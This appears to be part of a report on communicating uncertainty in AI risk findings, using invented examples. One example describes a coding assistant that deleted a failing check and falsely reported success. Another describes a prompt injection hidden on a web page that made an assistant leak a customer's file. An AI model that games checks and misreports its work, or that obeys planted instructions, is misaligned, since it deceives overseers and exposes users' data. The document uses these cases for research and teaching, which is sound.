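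Each section on a risk lists gaps in the evidence. On loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but that there was "still insufficient evidence to reliably determine" whether today's capabilities would grow into such a risk. Readers therefore get a judgement about the present and a separate statement of uncertainty about the future. The evidence stops before December 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the judgement about current systems already needs to be reviewed.

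An asterisk marks any reference published by a for-profit AI company, or with more than half its authors employed by one. This helps readers spot conflicts of interest, but the explanation is at the head of the reference list, where few policymakers will look. The asterisk also shows only who did the research, not how good it is.

The introduction does not define a scale of probability words or confidence levels like the climate panel's. The summary states that general-purpose AI "will likely automate" a wide range of cognitive tasks, but gives no figure for "likely". It also describes it as "plausible" that AI progress by 2030 will slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. This is a sensible use of the word in Lohn's sense, since all three can be plausible at once, but readers can't tell which is most probable. Bengio and colleagues partly fill this gap with forecasts developed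 with the Forecasting Research Institute.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) emphasises the "broad consensus" of the panel's 40 members, although none of them has to endorse every point. Readers can't tell from this consensus which findings are well supported, because experts can also agree that the evidence is poor.

### The 12-of-40 finding for three readers

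The testers who called their finding a "critical vulnerability" with "high confidence" could have replaced both labels with a few sentences. In the versions below, a second team has confirmed the 12 successes, and the testers used four wordings of the hidden instruction. The finding and the testers' estimates are still invented for illustration.

For a customer:

> In our tests, the assistant read web pages containing hidden instructions and sent a customer's file to an outside address in 12 of 40 attempts. A second team repeated the attack, so we are sure the flaw exists. If your assistant opens about 1,000 ordinary web pages a month, we put your chance of losing a file this way at about 3% a year, but it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 30%. This is a rough calculation based on four attack wordings and a survey of public web pages, with no data from customers. Email from strangers is probably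 riskier, but we have not tested it. A leak could expose anything from a business address to a medical history. A week of trials on your own system would greatly improve the estimate. Until then, we recommend that a staff member approve anything the assistant sends outside the company.

For a legislator:

> Text hidden on a web page can make an AI assistant leak private files. One assistant did so in 12 of 40 attempts in our tests. If 10,000 firms used it for ordinary browsing, we would expect about 300 leaks a year, but the number could be anywhere from 30 to 3,000. Our testers agree that the flaw is real and that, without reports from firms, its frequency is very uncertain. Most leaks would expose one person's file. Some would expose medical or financial records of people who never chose to use the assistant. Six months of incident reports from firms would narrow the estimate more than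 further laboratory tests would. You could require such reports now and decide on stricter rules later, or require staff approval for outgoing files now.

For a newspaper reader, under the headline "AI assistant leaked a file in 12 of 40 staged attacks":

> Security testers tricked an office AI assistant into sending out a customer's file by hiding instructions on a web page. This worked in 12 of 40 attempts. The testers staged the attacks themselves and have no evidence of a real theft. They estimate that a firm using the assistant for ordinary browsing has about a 3% chance of losing a file this way in a year, and a 97% chance of not losing one. They had no data from real firms, so the risk could be ten times higher or lower. Trials at real firms would give a better estimate. A leak could expose anything from an address to a medical record. You can ask companies that hold your records whether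 their AI assistants can send out files without staff approval.

The 3% comes from the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, who found planted instructions on about one page in 124,000. A firm that opens 12,000 pages a year and whose assistant obeys 30% of such instructions would lose a file with a probability of about

$$\frac{12{,}000}{124{,}000} \times 0.30 \approx 0.029$$

Sampling error in the 12 successes would account only for a range of about 2% to 4%. The much wider range of 0.3% to 30% reflects the testers' judgement about everything else that separates the test from real use. Printing the narrow range would have been misleading, and the British toolkit warns against presenting a range as final when it leaves out substantial uncertainties.

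The customer and the legislator receive the same estimate in different units, because one firm may accept a 3% risk, while 300 leaks a year could justify a law. The legislator's version also emphasizes that the testers agree about the uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that uncertainty experts agree on damages a source's credibility less than open conflict between them. If the testers disagree, they should still say so.

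The newspaper version states both the chance of a leak and the chance of no leak, which the toolkit recommends because people can react differently to the two. None of the versions contains a vague phrase such as "there is some uncertainty", which Kerr and colleagues advise against using in place of a numerical range.

### A capability and a misaligned tendency

Capability findings need an extra distinction between what the developer believes and what it has decided to do. The following finding is invented:

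> Four of 20 novices with access to Model X completed a laboratory procedure using a harmless microbe, compared with three of 20 who had only the internet. The study was too small to show whether the model helped. We estimate a 10% chance (range 3% to 30%) that Model X could substantially help a novice make a known biological weapon. We cannot estimate how often anyone would try. The 10% estimate is based mainly on expert opinion and on tests of an earlier version. If the model can provide such help, the worst outcome is an attack that kills thousands of people. A larger study will finish in March, and we would raise our estimate if it shows that the model clearly helps. We have switched on our strictest biology filters. We would do this at any probability above 2%, so the filters do not mean we have found the model dangerous. Researchers whose legitimate work is blocked can apply for access.

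Readers can check the phrase "too small" by calculating an interval for the difference. The model's group did 5 percentage points better, but the 95% interval runs from about 19 points worse to 29 points better.

A finding about a misaligned tendency also has to keep a staged test apart from ordinary use. This one is invented too:

> We gave a coding assistant a task it could not complete honestly. In 30 of 100 runs, it deleted a failing check and reported that everything worked. In a random sample of 5,000 ordinary sessions, our reviewers found two similar cases. They caught eight of ten cases we had planted, so we estimate that this happens in about 5 of every 10,000 sessions, with a range of 1 to 20. We are much less sure why it happens. When we told the assistant it could report failure, it deleted the check and claimed success in only one of 100 runs. We put the chance that it also hides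 failures outside coding at 25%, with a range of 10% to 50%, because we have not yet tested other kinds of work. Finding similar behaviour in other tasks would raise our estimate. A hidden fault could be harmless in a game but dangerous in medical software. You can protect yourself by running your checks on a copy the assistant cannot edit.

The developer gives a rate in the test, a rate in use, and the chance of a broader tendency. A headline writer will probably choose the 30%, because it is the most dramatic. The developer could make this less likely by reporting the ordinary sessions first.

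### Where these versions could still fail

Most readers of a finding will see only a headline or a summary. eWeek ran a story about the United Nations panel under the headline *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026), and its opening sentence reported that nobody can guarantee AI won't cause such harm. The panel's executive summary says there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. It separately warns that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The headline fairly paraphrases the second statement, but the article's opening combines the two.

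"Leaked a file in 12 of 40 staged attacks" is harder to distort because it keeps the number, the setting and the event together. An editor could still cut it to "AI assistant leaked customer's file". The strength of the evidence is even easier to lose, since someone can quote "about 3% a year" and leave out the range. Putting the range in the same sentence helps, but no wording can stop someone from cutting it.

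None of the versions depends on a separate table of definitions, which many readers would never open. Belief and plausibility work badly without one because readers need the definitions to avoid mistaking plausibility for probability. A strength-of-knowledge rating works a little better because most people can guess what "weak" means, though not that Flage and Aven would apply it if a single condition failed.

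A reader might also mistake a precautionary rating for a discovery, which could easily happen with Anthropic's "low" rating in August 2026. The invented capability finding guards against this by giving the 10% estimate and the 2% cutoff separately. Readers could still see "10%" and "kills thousands" together and think there is a one-in-ten chance of an attack. The sentence about how often anyone would try is meant to prevent this, but nobody has tested whether it works.

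### Which parts have experimental support

Nobody has tested the six-part format as a whole. Some of its elements have good support from experiments on other topics, and the rest are plausible advice.

| Element | Experimental evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range in the sentence | Readers come closer to the intended probability, with little loss of trust | Tests with AI findings and with ministers |
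| Sentences explaining the evidence, disagreement and prospect of new information | Military officers took these into account separately from the probability | A direct comparison with confidence labels |
| An admission that evidence is weak | Readers notice it, but trust the information less | A wording that informs readers without lowering their estimate of likelihood |
| Belief and plausibility | None with non-experts in Lohn's brief | Any test of whether readers understand the pair |
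| The test setting in the headline, belief separate from action, and advice on what to do | No direct test | Everything |

Risk analysts seem to like more than a bare probability. Thekdi and Aven (2025), in *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects*, asked them which statements they most preferred and which they found most informative, trustworthy and justified. The best-rated statements included judgements about uncertainty and the strength of knowledge. But analysts already know the vocabulary, and a format they like may still confuse a customer. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their report card is untested.

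Formats can change people's judgements. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices* (2025), healthcare professionals rated identical scenarios with a traditional risk grid and with a graphical version that showed uncertainty. Their ratings differed systematically between the two formats, especially for probability. The comparison does not establish which ratings were better, and a trial of AI findings would need correct answers to compare against.

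### A trial to compare the formats

Researchers could write a set of invented AI findings and fix the likelihood, the strength of the evidence and the severity of each one in advance. For example, the likelihood could be 5% or 40%, the evidence weak or strong, and the harm minor or serious, which gives eight combinations. They would then present each finding in one of five formats:

- a label such as "critical, high confidence"
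- a probability with a range
- a probability with a range and a strength-of-knowledge rating
- belief and plausibility
- the six-part text

Each participant would see only one randomly assigned format. The trial should recruit members of the public, people who buy software for companies, and legislators' staff, because the same wording may not suit all of them.

The main outcome would be the share of participants whose estimate of the *writer's* probability falls within the intended range. Participants would give their own opinion separately, since weak evidence can reasonably affect that. A second measure would show whether readers confuse confidence with likelihood. If $\bar{L}$ is the average estimate of the writer's probability, then for findings with the same stated likelihood

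$$\text{leakage} = \bar{L}_{\text{strong evidence}} - \bar{L}_{\text{weak evidence}}$$

A perfect format would have zero leakage. Researchers could calculate the same difference between findings with serious and minor harm, to see whether readers think an outcome is more likely because it is frightening.

Participants should also make a decision, such as switching the assistant off, restricting it or waiting for more tests. If the researchers state how bad each outcome would be, they can work out the best choice and count how many participants make it. That would help settle the objection about two figures, because a format that improves understanding but leads to worse decisions would not be worth using.

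Researchers should measure trust with separate questions about honesty and competence. According to *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, admitting uncertainty may make a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent, and averaging the two ratings could hide both effects. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* also recommends measuring long-term responses, so the researchers should contact participants again a few weeks later, tell some of them that the finding turned out to be wrong, and ask about trust again.

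To test how accurately people can pass on a finding written in each format, participants would write a headline and a one-sentence summary of it. A second group would read only those and estimate the likelihood, the strength of the evidence and the severity. A format could work well for the first group and badly for the second, and most people would encounter a real finding as the second group does, through headlines and summaries.

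A study would need about 360 people per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in correct estimates. It would need about 700 per format, or 3,500 in all, to detect a change in trust as small as the one van der Bles and colleagues found when they added a range. An online panel could supply that many people. Researchers could not recruit nearly as many legislators' staff, so they should show each staff member several findings and accept a less precise answer.
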